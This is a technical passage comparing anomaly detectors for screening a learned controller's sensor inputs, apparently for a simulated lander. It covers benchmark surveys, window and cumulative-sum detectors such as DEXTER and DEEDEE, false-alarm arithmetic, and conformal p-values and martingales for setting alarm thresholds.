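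Masking can occur even when the share of anomalies is low. Another satellite dataset has only 71 anomalies among 5,803 rows, or 1.2 per cent, yet local outlier factor scored 0.56 and neighbour distance scored 0.95. Since 71 is more than twice the largest k, these anomalies can mask one another too.

The two surveys also tested local outlier factor differently. Campos and colleagues compared it only with other neighbour-based detectors, not with isolation forest. According to Bouman and colleagues, the Campos study also selected settings instead of averaging over them, which favours a detector that is sensitive to k. Nobody appears to have rerun one survey under the other's protocol, so it is unknown how much each of these causes contributed.

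### Why the surveys differ on significance

Han and colleagues report that no unsupervised detector is significantly better than all the others, whereas Bouman and colleagues report many significant differences. These findings are compatible because Bouman and colleagues count how many other detectors each one beats.

Bouman and colleagues' study also has no winner by the first standard. At the 5 per cent level, extended isolation forest significantly beats 14 of the other 32 detectors, mostly neural networks and local methods near the bottom of the table. It is not significantly better than the remaining 18, which include ordinary isolation forest and both forms of neighbour distance. No detector is significantly better than any of these 18 or extended isolation forest.

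Differences in design probably account for the rest. A survey of 33 detectors includes more weak ones to beat than a survey of 14. Averaging over settings also removes some random variation, whereas Han and colleagues used each detector's default settings and tested it on 30 per cent of the rows. Their significance test compares all 91 pairs of the 14 detectors and corrects for the number of comparisons, so the strongest difference needs a p-value below about 0.0005 to be significant.

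### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) compared a new detector with 16 established ones on 47 tables from *ADBench*. It again scored the detectors on the same rows used to fit them.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diop's detector, WAND | 0.777 | 5.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 6.04 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.729 | 7.54 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.730 | 8.80 |
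| Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 10.11 |

Two methods must differ by 3.6 places in rank for the difference to be significant. Isolation forest is therefore significantly better than local outlier factor, but not significantly better than neighbour distance. WAND is not significantly better than isolation forest, and on a subset of 16 datasets it scored 0.821 to isolation forest's 0.854.

The means may not all cover the same datasets, because Diop skipped the slower detectors on tables with more than 20,000 rows. If all 17 detectors had run on every dataset, their ranks would average 9. They average 8.35, so some results must be missing.

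The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. The one-class support vector machine came 12th by average rank but had the highest mean area under the precision-recall curve (0.401). This measure gives more weight to whether the highest-scoring rows are real anomalies, which is closer to what matters for an alarm.

Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, came closer to the conditions of an input screen by fitting 20 detectors to clean data only. They tested the detectors on 121 datasets. Neighbour distance and local outlier factor had the best average ranks, just ahead of the researchers' own neural method, DEAN. Isolation forest ranked lower. Here too, no detector was significantly better than all the others.

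This is roughly what one would expect from how the detectors work. Clean fitting data contains no copies of an anomaly that would make it look normal, which helps the neighbour-based detectors. Isolation forest also loses an advantage, because the range it draws splits from no longer includes the anomalies' extreme values.

The study doesn't prove that clean data caused the change, because the datasets differ too. According to Klüttermann and colleagues, only 57 of the 121 datasets are uncorrelated. Many of the others appear to be variants of the same image and text collections, with a different class treated as normal in each. Fitting the same detectors to the same datasets with and without anomalies would show whether clean data was the cause.

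DEAN did better than every other detector on the larger half of the datasets. Klüttermann and colleagues think distance-based detectors benefit from benchmarks with few features, many rows and fairly simple anomalies. The result is therefore encouraging for screening the lander's raw observation, which has few features and many rows, but less so for screening hundreds of hidden units.

### How far the results carry over to control inputs

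The surveys treat each row as a separate case, so shuffling the rows would not change the results. In a lander recording, a sensor that jams for 200 steps adds 200 nearly identical rows. Under the usual protocol, these rows would mask one another, and local outlier factor with k = 20 would look useless against the fault. The same detector might catch the fault immediately if the engineer fitted it to clean flights.

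The share of anomalies in these tables also bears little relation to the share in data from a machine in operation. In Bouman and colleagues' collection, it ranges from 0.03 per cent (30 of 95,156 rows) to 75 per cent (147 of 195), whereas the data used to fit a screen should contain no anomalies.

The space shuttle dataset, which has nine readings on the position of the shuttle's radiators, is probably the most like the lander's. Bouman and colleagues report AUROCs of 1.00 for isolation forest, 0.82 for neighbour distance and 0.58 for local outlier factor. But they fitted the detectors to 3,511 anomalies along with the normal rows, so the two neighbour-based detectors may work much better as a screen than these results suggest. The histogram detector's 0.99 on the same data suggests that most of the anomalies are easy to find by checking one feature at a time.

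None of the main rankings uses a deployed threshold. Suppose that clean and abnormal scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and that the threshold allows false alarms on 1 per cent of clean steps. The AUROCs in Diop's table would then correspond to these detection rates:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 9% |
| Neighbour distance | 0.729 | 7% |
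| Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 4% |

All three would be poor screens, and the differences between them would hardly matter. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so a detector with a lower AUROC may well catch more faults at a strict threshold. The surveys can't measure detection delay because they use tables of separate cases, which don't record when a fault begins.

### Using a survey to choose a detector

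Surveys are most useful for drawing up a shortlist of detectors. Neighbour distance does well under almost every protocol and is not very sensitive to k. Extended isolation forest is a good second candidate when combined with a range check, which covers a weakness that surveys don't test. Local outlier factor is worth including if the fitting data are clean, despite its poor results in the largest survey. There is little reason to start with a complicated neural detector for a handful of sensor readings, since several ranked near the bottom in Bouman and colleagues' study.

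The engineer has to rank the shortlisted detectors using data from the machine itself. The engineer can fit each detector to the same clean flights, set every threshold for the same false-alarm rate, and compare detection rates and delays on injected faults. Repeating the comparison with different values of k and random seeds shows how stable the ranking is. If it keeps changing, the engineer may as well choose the detector that is fastest or easiest to maintain.

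## Screening sequences instead of single inputs

A screen that scores one observation at a time can miss a fault that shows only in a sequence of readings. If the lander's height sensor freezes at 0.46 during a descent, each reading is an ordinary height, but a working sensor would not give the same height ten times in a row while the craft is falling. A height sensor that drifts by 0.001 per step is wrong by 0.1 after 100 steps, or two seconds, though each reading can still look normal by itself.

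Mittag and colleagues tested faults of this kind on the lander in their November 2026 comparison of detectors. In one test they shuffled some of the readings in time, so that each value was genuine but came at the wrong moment. Two detectors that score single observations, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.65. A detector that summarised recent observations reached 0.94. In another test, the craft's movements grew larger over 200 steps. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.53, the summary detector 0.66 and a dynamics-model detector 0.73. All three scores are low, partly because the first steps of a gradual fault are almost identical to clean flight.

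### Window features

A window detector keeps the last few observations, calculates summary statistics from them, and passes those statistics to an ordinary detector such as isolation forest. The window moves forward one step at a time, so the detector produces a score at every step once the first window is full. The table shows three summary statistics for invented height readings.

| Five readings, oldest first | Mean | Standard deviation | Average change per step |
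|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Frozen: 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled: 0.46, 0.50, 0.42, 0.48, 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Three steps late: 0.56, 0.54, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The average change per step separates the frozen and shuffled readings from the normal ones. The late readings can't be distinguished from normal ones, because every normal descent passes through a mean height of 0.52. The exception is the start of the delay, when the readings jump back by a few steps, but that jump soon leaves the window.

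Detecting a delay requires the controller's actions as well as its observations. In the November 2026 tests, Mittag and colleagues delayed the observations but not the recorded actions, so the two no longer matched. The dynamics-model detector, which uses both, had an AUROC of 0.73. Their own detector, which scores how likely each movement is, had an AUROC of 0.68 when given the action and 0.52 without it.

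### The cumulative sum

Another way to use a sequence is to add up the anomaly scores themselves. The cumulative sum rule starts with S = 0 and updates it at each step:

S = max(0, S + score − mean)

The mean is the average score on clean data. S rises when a score is above the mean and falls when a score is below it, but never drops below zero. The screen raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

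In the following run, the clean mean is 0.45 and the threshold for S is 0.30. A fault begins at step 4.

| Step | Score | Score − mean | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The alarm comes at step 8, a delay of four steps. If clean scores sometimes reach 0.55, no threshold on single scores could catch this fault without raising false alarms.

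With this version of the rule, a threshold that suits short flights would raise too many false alarms on long ones. Clean scores are above the mean about as often as below it, so nothing steadily pulls S back to zero. If the scores are independent, the typical size of S grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 11 standard deviations after 200 steps to 18 after 500.

The usual remedy is to subtract a small extra amount, called the slack, at each step. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends a slack of half the shift the engineer wants to catch, and gives half a standard deviation as a common default. The table compares that default, with an alarm at S = 5 standard deviations, against a threshold of three standard deviations on single scores. It gives the average number of steps to an alarm for independent, normally distributed scores.

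| Rise in the average score | Cumulative sum | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 930 | 740 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 161 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 44 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2 |

The cumulative sum is about four times as fast on small rises and slightly slower on large ones.

*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) says the rule is mainly used to detect gradual shifts. But when Mittag and colleagues applied it directly to the lander's readings in *OOD-RL-Bench*, its average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and it was not the best detector even for gradual drift. This is probably because the readings change during every normal flight. A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its height is above average for the first part of the flight and below average for the rest, and a running total picks up both departures.

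It is safer to add up anomaly scores than raw readings, and to subtract the clean average for the same stage of the flight. Mittag and colleagues did something similar in their detector, which averages its scores over 20 steps. Using a separate clean average for each time step, instead of one for the whole episode, shortened the mean delay by 16 steps. This works if all episodes follow a similar timetable. For a lander that descends at varying speeds, height may be a better guide to the stage of flight than time.

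### How DEXTER works

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines window features, isolation forests and a cumulative sum. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the clean recordings into windows of ten steps.
2. Take each state number separately and calculate hundreds of features from its ten values, using a Python library called tsfresh. They include the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between each value and earlier ones, and the strength of different frequencies.
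3. Fit one isolation forest to the features of each state number.
4. In operation, calculate the same features for the last ten observations, score each state number with its own forest, and average the scores.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of features at 794 per state variable, or 6,352 at every step for the lander's eight variables. Nasvytis and colleagues chose such a broad set so that the detector wouldn't be built around one kind of fault.

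Separate forests can't detect a broken relation between state numbers, such as leg contact high above the ground. Averaging also dilutes a fault in one sensor. If a fault raises one of the lander's eight scores from 0.45 to 0.69, the average rises by only 0.03. A cumulative sum can partly compensate for this if the fault lasts.

DEXTER+C is the version that uses the cumulative sum, with no slack term. During setup, the program calculates the mean score from half of the held-out clean data, then runs the sum over each episode in the other half and records its highest value. The threshold is the level that 99 per cent of those episodes stay below, so the target is false alarms in 1 per cent of clean episodes.

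The published procedure may miss that target, because it resets negative sums to zero in operation but not when setting the threshold. Suppose a clean episode scores 0.01 below the mean for 100 steps and then 0.01 above it for 100 steps. Without the reset, the sum falls to −1 and returns to 0, so its highest value is 0. With the reset, it ends at 1. The threshold can therefore be too low, and the engineer should use the same rule for setting the threshold and for operation.

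### Tests on autocorrelated noise

Earlier tests of detectors for learned controllers mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often persist. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes a run of similar errors. They therefore generated autocorrelated noise, in which each value carries over part of an earlier one:

noise now = φ × earlier noise + a new random amount

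The earlier noise comes from one step back in one-step correlation and from two steps back in two-step correlation. The examples of both use φ = 0.95.

The controllers had trained with independent noise. At a random point in each test episode, the noise became autocorrelated, while its strength was meant to stay the same. A detector therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting the presence of noise. The light, medium and strong noise levels reduced a controller's reward by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent respectively.

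The tests used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher). In some tests the noise affected only the observations, and in others it changed the state itself. The table shows some of the results with strong noise. Both detectors used a cumulative sum to raise alarms. An episode without an alarm counted as a delay of about 200 steps, so a figure near 200 means that the detector almost never detected the fault.

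| Task and noise | AUROC, dynamics model | AUROC, DEXTER | Delay, dynamics model | Delay, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, observations, one-step | 0.60 | 0.93 | 199 | 15 |
| Acrobot, observations, one-step | 0.50 | 0.99 | 177 | 8 |
| Reacher, observations, one-step | 0.87 | 0.97 | 18 | 12 |
| Reacher, observations, two-step | 0.50 | 0.61 | 201 | 111 |
| Cartpole, state, one-step | 0.59 | 0.84 | 45 | 24 |
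| Reacher, state, one-step | 0.51 | 0.55 | 196 | 199 |

Across all noise levels, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 tests on these tasks. But on the robot arm, it sometimes did only slightly better than guessing.

Correlated noise is hard for a dynamics model to detect because it changes little from one step to the next. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two consecutive noise values has a standard deviation of 1.41. For noise of the same overall strength with a one-step correlation of 0.95, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The fault makes the readings smoother, so the next reading may be no harder to predict than before.

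### Losses on severe faults

Nasvytis and colleagues also tested five standard dynamics faults: scaling the controller's action, adding noise to it, shifting it by a fixed amount, changing the mass of the machine, and applying an outside force. The table gives the results for Cartpole.

| Fault | AUROC, minor: dynamics model | AUROC, minor: DEXTER | AUROC, severe: dynamics model | AUROC, severe: DEXTER |
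|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled action | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Noisy action | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Shifted action | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Changed mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Outside force | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The dynamics model detected all five severe faults within three steps on average. DEXTER+C took at least 50 steps, and its average delay for the severe outside force was the full 200 steps.

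Oddly, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe fault than for the minor one in nine of the ten pairs on Cartpole and Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected DEXTER to do worse than the dynamics model on severe faults because it needs a longer run of data. That need could explain a delay in detecting faults, but not a lower score for a stronger fault. On Cartpole, a severe fault may topple the pole before a window fills with abnormal readings, but Reacher's robot arm has no similar failure that ends the run early. Isolation forest's scores level off outside the range of the clean data, which would limit the gain from a stronger fault but not cause a drop.

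The pattern is harder to interpret because AUROCs below 0.5 are subtracted from 1 before being reported. A reported 0.75 could therefore mean that abnormal steps usually scored lower than clean ones, in which case an alarm for high scores would miss most of them.

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both detectors together. Given these results, that makes sense for the lander, using the dynamics model for sudden, severe faults and a window detector for weak, persistent ones.

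### The cost of hundreds of features

In their November 2026 comparison, Mittag and colleagues timed DEXTER on six tasks. Scoring each step took about 4 milliseconds on the lander and 117 on a version of the video game *Breakout* with 128 input numbers, with a median of 18 across the tasks. The lander's scoring time is about a fifth of its 20-millisecond limit, while the time for *Breakout* is nearly six times that limit.

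These are averages, which the researchers obtained by dividing the time to score whole recordings by the number of steps. They don't show the slowest single step, which is what matters in a control loop. A small onboard processor could also be much slower than the researchers' computer. Fitting took between 2 and 100 minutes.

The same comparison included a much simpler window detector that uses only means, spreads and differences between consecutive readings. It took about 14 microseconds per step. On the lander, it did as well as DEXTER on the four faults common to all the tasks, with an AUROC of 0.913 to DEXTER's 0.907, though DEXTER's average over all six tasks was slightly higher. For a machine with a few sensors, there is little reason to start with hundreds of features.

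### DEEDEE: two features instead of hundreds

Aljaafari and colleagues kept DEXTER's ten-step windows and separate isolation forests but reduced the features to two per state number. The first is a mean. Their abstract describes it as the mean of the episode, but the method section calculates it over the window. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

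Here d is the sum of the nine squared differences. The similarity is highest when all ten values are equal and falls towards zero as the latest value moves away from the others. The constant s makes no practical difference, because rescaling a feature doesn't change an isolation forest's scores. The width σ matters because almost every similarity is close to zero if σ is too small.

The researchers fitted the detector to 45 episodes and tested it on 100, using Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The table shows averages of the AUROCs they reported.

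| Tests | Dynamics model | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelated noise in observations (12 tests) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Autocorrelated noise in the state (12 tests) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Standard faults, minor and severe (20 tests) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat the dynamics model in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but their results include one loss on the robot arm, where DEEDEE scored 0.82 and the dynamics model 0.87. DEEDEE also remained weak on severe standard faults on that arm. On four of the five, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while the dynamics model scored at least 0.95.

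They do not explain why two features that ignore the order of the earlier values detect autocorrelated noise. A short calculation suggests that correlation changes both features a great deal, even though neither measures it directly. When noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the errors partly cancel, and the mean of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32. With a one-step correlation of 0.95, they cancel much less, and the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92. The same change lowers the average of d, for the noise alone, from 18 to about 4.

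DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to fit, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics model and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The researchers don't report the time to score a step or the detection delay. On the lander, eight forests of 100 trees would need at most 6,400 comparisons per step, plus a little arithmetic for the features, so DEEDEE should easily score a step within 20 milliseconds.

The accuracy is less certain to carry over to a screen fitted to clean flights. The description of the experiment suggests that the 45 fitting episodes also contained faults. The researchers chose σ using another 100 episodes. If those contained labelled faults too, an engineer with only clean data couldn't repeat the procedure.

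### Window length and delay

A longer window averages out more noise, so it can reveal a smaller fault. But it also holds more readings from before the fault, which delay the alarm. Suppose a sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and suddenly starts reading a fixed amount too high. The screen raises an alarm when the window's mean is three standard errors above normal. The table gives the number of steps until the expected mean reaches that level.

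| Sensor error | 10-step window | 50-step window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 43 |
| 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

The short window detects the two larger errors about twice as fast, but its expected mean never reaches the threshold when the error is the smallest of the three.

Mittag and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the number of steps over which their detector averages its scores. For medium-severity faults on six tasks, averaging over 20 steps instead of 1 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. On the lander, the four extra steps of delay would take 80 milliseconds.

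The window also has to be long enough to contain the pattern the engineer wants to detect. DEXTER's ten steps cover a fifth of a second on the lander, so a wobble that repeats once a second would look like a gentle slope. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using several window lengths at once. A single-observation screen can run alongside them to catch sudden faults and to cover the first steps of a flight, before any window is full. Each added detector can raise its own false alarms, so the engineer has to set the thresholds for all the detectors together.

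## Setting the threshold and deciding what an alarm does

A detector only produces scores, so the engineer has to choose the score at which the screen raises an alarm and what the machine does next. The engineer should make these choices together, because more false alarms are acceptable when a needless switch to the fallback does little harm.

### False alarms at 50 decisions a second

At 50 decisions a second, a screen scores 180,000 observations an hour, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many alarms. The last column of the table assumes that false alarms are independent.

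| False-alarm rate per step | False alarms per hour | Clean 500-step flights with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | practically all |
| 0.5% | 900 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 5% |
| 0.000056% | 0.1 | 0.03% |

The last row is a rate of one false alarm in ten hours, or about 5.6 in ten million steps. To test whether a screen achieves this rate, we can count false alarms on clean inputs. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in N independent clean steps is about e^(−rN). Ruling out a rate of r or worse with 95 per cent confidence requires that chance to be at most 0.05, so rN must be at least about 3. For one false alarm in ten hours, N is 5.4 million steps, or 30 hours of clean running without an alarm. If one alarm does occur, the test has to last about 47 hours.

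In real data, steps aren't independent, and false alarms tend to come in bursts. The 30-hour figure still applies if the engineer counts each burst as one alarm and the bursts are independent, but the bursts may not be independent if their cause lasts for hours. An engineer who tests for 30 hours in calm air will also learn little about false alarms in wind.

### How many alarms are real

Faults are usually rare, so most alarms can be false even when the screen detects nearly every fault. Suppose one step in 10,000 is abnormal and the screen has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 10 million steps it raises 950 real alarms and 499,950 false ones, so about 0.2 per cent of its alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent barely changes this share. Lowering the false-alarm rate changes it a great deal:

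| False-alarm rate per step | Share of alarms that are real, at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 49% |
| 0.001% | 90% |

The table is optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate too.

Counting faults can be more useful than counting steps. If each fault lasts 200 steps and one step in 10,000 is abnormal, a fault occurs about once every 11 hours. If a screen catches every fault and raises one false alarm every ten hours, about half of its alarms will be real.

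### Four threshold rules

An engineer with only clean data can set the threshold in several ways, all of which use the calibration set.

| Rule | When the screen raises an alarm | What the engineer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | The score passes, say, the 99th percentile of clean step scores | Share of clean steps that raise an alarm |
| Maximum | The score passes the highest clean score | Nothing directly; the rate depends on the amount of data |
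| Per-episode maximum | The score passes a high percentile of the clean flights' highest scores | Share of clean flights with an alarm |
| Conformal p-value | The p-value is at or below a chosen level α | Chance of a false alarm, for a step or a flight |

The percentile rule is simple, but the percentiles people commonly use are far too low for a control loop. The 95th percentile gives 9,000 false alarms an hour by design. The maximum rule sets a much higher threshold, but a single odd reading in the calibration set can raise it above the scores of most faults.

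A conformal p-value states how high a new score ranks among the calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the guarantee that if the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration data, the chance that p is at or below α is at most α. "Exchangeable" means that every ordering of the data is equally likely, so with n calibration scores, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It comes first with probability 1/(n + 1) and in the top two with probability 2/(n + 1).

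Any detector is guaranteed to keep its false-alarm rate within the limit as long as the calibration data weren't used to fit it, but a poor detector will miss more faults.

For the lander, each calibration score can be the highest score in one clean flight. With 40 calibration flights and α at 5 per cent, the screen raises an alarm when a score exceeds the second-highest of the 40 maxima. A new clean flight triggers an alarm with probability 2/41, or 4.9 per cent.

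With n calibration flights, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 20 flights that is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, so 20 flights are too few to guarantee a lower false-alarm rate per flight. Even if the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, the next clean flight has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. At ten seconds a flight, that means about 17 flights an hour with a false alarm. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours, or one in 3,600 flights, would take at least 3,599 calibration flights.

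Percentiles of so few flights can also be misleading. Under most software's default interpolation, the 95th percentile of 20 maxima lies just above the second-highest. Almost 2 in 21 clean flights would exceed it, which is nearly 10 per cent instead of the intended 5.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. A set of 20 flights may happen to contain no unusual ones, which makes the threshold too low. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 20 flights' maximum scores, 5 per cent of such sets give a true false-alarm rate above 14 per cent per flight. This is one reason for the final check on separate flights.

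Hennhöfer and colleagues describe two ways to get smaller p-values from limited data. Cross-conformal calibration divides the clean data into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a detector fitted to the other nine. All the clean flights then contribute calibration scores, but the guarantee is only approximate. The second method fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reads p-values from its tail. These p-values can be as small as the engineer likes, but they have no guarantee. Engineers with 20,000 clean steps who want one false alarm in ten hours would rely on the curve for events 90 times rarer than any they could measure from the data.

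### Why consecutive steps break the guarantee

Consecutive observations from a flight are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would give a sequence that no real flight could produce. Treating them as exchangeable can make the false-alarm rate much higher than intended.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every step in a flight has the same score, but the score differs from flight to flight. Twenty calibration flights of 500 steps provide 10,000 scores, and the engineer sets the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of steps. Since there are only 20 different values, the threshold falls on the highest one. One new flight in 21 exceeds it and raises an alarm at all 500 steps. The long-run false-alarm rate is therefore 4.8 per cent of steps, 48 times the target.

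Real flights are less extreme, but the remedy is still to treat each whole flight as one example and calibrate on its highest score. This requires only that clean flights be exchangeable, which is reasonable if they start from the same range of conditions and the machine hasn't changed.

The method for checking the false-alarm rate can also hide problems. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests one of its monitors on streams drawn at random from the same 500 scores that serve as its reference. As the paper acknowledges, these streams contain no scores outside the reference range, but new clean flights sometimes produce them.

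### Betting against normal operation

A single small p-value is weak evidence of a fault, but a run of them is strong evidence. A conformal martingale combines them in the form of a bet. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, at each input, multiplies it by

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they should be in normal operation, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bettor has no way to profit on average. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital to 125.

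According to *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a screen that raises an alarm when the capital passes 1/α has at most an α chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided the inputs are independent and come from one distribution. A threshold of 100 would limit that chance to 1 per cent for the whole run.

Cai and Koutsoukos used this method in their 2020 study of a simulated braking car. They fitted two networks to 8,160 clean images and calibrated them on another 2,040. One was an autoencoder, whose score was the error in the rebuilt image. The other mapped clean images close to a fixed point, and its score was the distance from that point. They converted each score to a p-value and combined the p-values with a martingale that averages over all values of ε.

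Camera frames are correlated, so a martingale over a whole drive would grow even in clean conditions. To avoid this, the autoencoder screen generates several reconstructions of each frame, combines their p-values, and feeds the logarithm of the result into a cumulative sum. The distance screen instead combines the p-values of only the last few frames. The table shows some of the results at 20 frames a second. Both screens detected all 92 rainy runs at these settings.

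| Screen | Reconstructions or frames combined | Threshold | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay, in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 42 | 2 of 108 | 17.9 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 156 | 0 of 108 | 18.7 |
| Distance | 5 | 9 | 1 of 108 | 20.9 |
| Distance | 10 | 14 | 0 of 108 | 17.8 |
| Distance | 20 | 16 | 1 of 108 | 12.0 |
| Distance | 20 | 17 | 0 of 108 | 13.3 |

These are good results for a first test, but they don't establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 108 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent of runs. The clean run that Cai and Koutsoukos plot lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the test covered less than 13 minutes of clean driving, which can rule out only rates above about 14 false alarms an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same runs they report, which would make the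 results look better.

The thresholds did not come from the conformal guarantee, and the results suggest that the guarantee didn't hold. The distance screen's threshold of 16 appears to apply to the natural logarithm of the martingale, so the martingale itself had to reach almost 9 million to trigger an alarm. If the p-values had been independent and uniform, the chance of any false alarm in the roughly 15,000 clean frames would have been below 0.2 per cent. One false alarm still occurred, probably because neighbouring frames had similar scores.

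The 2020 formula for the p-value also leaves out the +1 in both the numerator and the denominator. A frame that scores above the whole calibration set then has a p-value of 0, which makes the martingale infinite. Restoring both keeps the p-value above 0 and the martingale finite.

In the self-driving test, the screens flagged every set of painted lines, but Cai and Koutsoukos do not report the number of false alarms on clean drives. The calibration set had only 127 images.

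### Later versions and successors

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, correct their claim in the earlier study that the p-values of the autoencoder's reconstructions were independent and uniform. They now say this is not the case because the reconstructions all come from the same input.

They also choose the distance screen's window by measuring how long scores stay correlated. In the braking car, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so they used a window of ten. Neighbouring frames inside that window are still correlated. Using only every tenth frame would bring the scores closer to independence but slow detection.

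The new study adds recordings from a real car. The clean data came from a motorway drive in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar data from a residential area in sunshine. At the reported settings, the detector raised no false alarms in 50 clean 20-second episodes, and its average delay was between 10 and 16 frames, or roughly 1.5 to 2.25 seconds at seven frames a second. The clean episodes total less than 17 minutes of driving, and the two recordings differed in both weather and surroundings, which probably made detection easier. Cai and Koutsoukos also shuffled the frames of the clean drive before splitting them into fitting and calibration sets, so many calibration frames had near-copies in the fitting data.

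More recent methods are designed to give stronger guarantees over long runs. A martingale with a fixed ε loses capital during normal operation and must regain it before raising an alarm. With ε at 0.5, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.19 per clean step. After 500 clean steps, a fault that produces p-values of 0.01 would need about 63 steps to raise the capital to 100. The same fault at the start of the flight would need three.

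*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses this by starting a new bet at every step, while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. In its tests on artificial data and altered photographs, the detection delay depended only weakly on how long normal operation had lasted. The theory on delay assumes that conditions change once and then stay the same, so it doesn't cover gradual wear or faults that come and go. The running time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of steps, which would be a burden for a system running for hours at 50 steps a second.

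*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also runs many martingales, and warns that limiting the false-alarm risk of each one does not limit the risk over the whole run. If each has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a new one starts at every step, the limits add up to 100 per cent after 100 steps, or two seconds. Dividing a 1 per cent risk equally among the 500 steps of a lander flight would raise the threshold from 100 to 50,000. The paper also notes that even the limit on a single martingale is unproved when every p-value uses the same fixed calibration set, so it checks the false-alarm rate by experiment.

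*OT-DETECT* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on physical systems, instead limits the chance of a false alarm up to a chosen end time. This would suit a lander, whose flights are short. But the method assumes that the quantity it adds up has no upward trend in normal operation. Mittag and colleagues found in July 2026 that several detectors' scores drifted during clean flights, so the lander's scores may violate this assumption.

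For work on dependence between inputs, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) cites *CODiT* (2023), a conformal method for time series, and a 2024 study of conformal guarantees for dependent data in physical systems.

### How much the rule matters

The threshold rule can matter more than the detector. In the July 2026 lander tests, the dynamics-model detector used a maximum-score threshold and took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested the same kind of detector with a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and it took an average of 12.5 steps.

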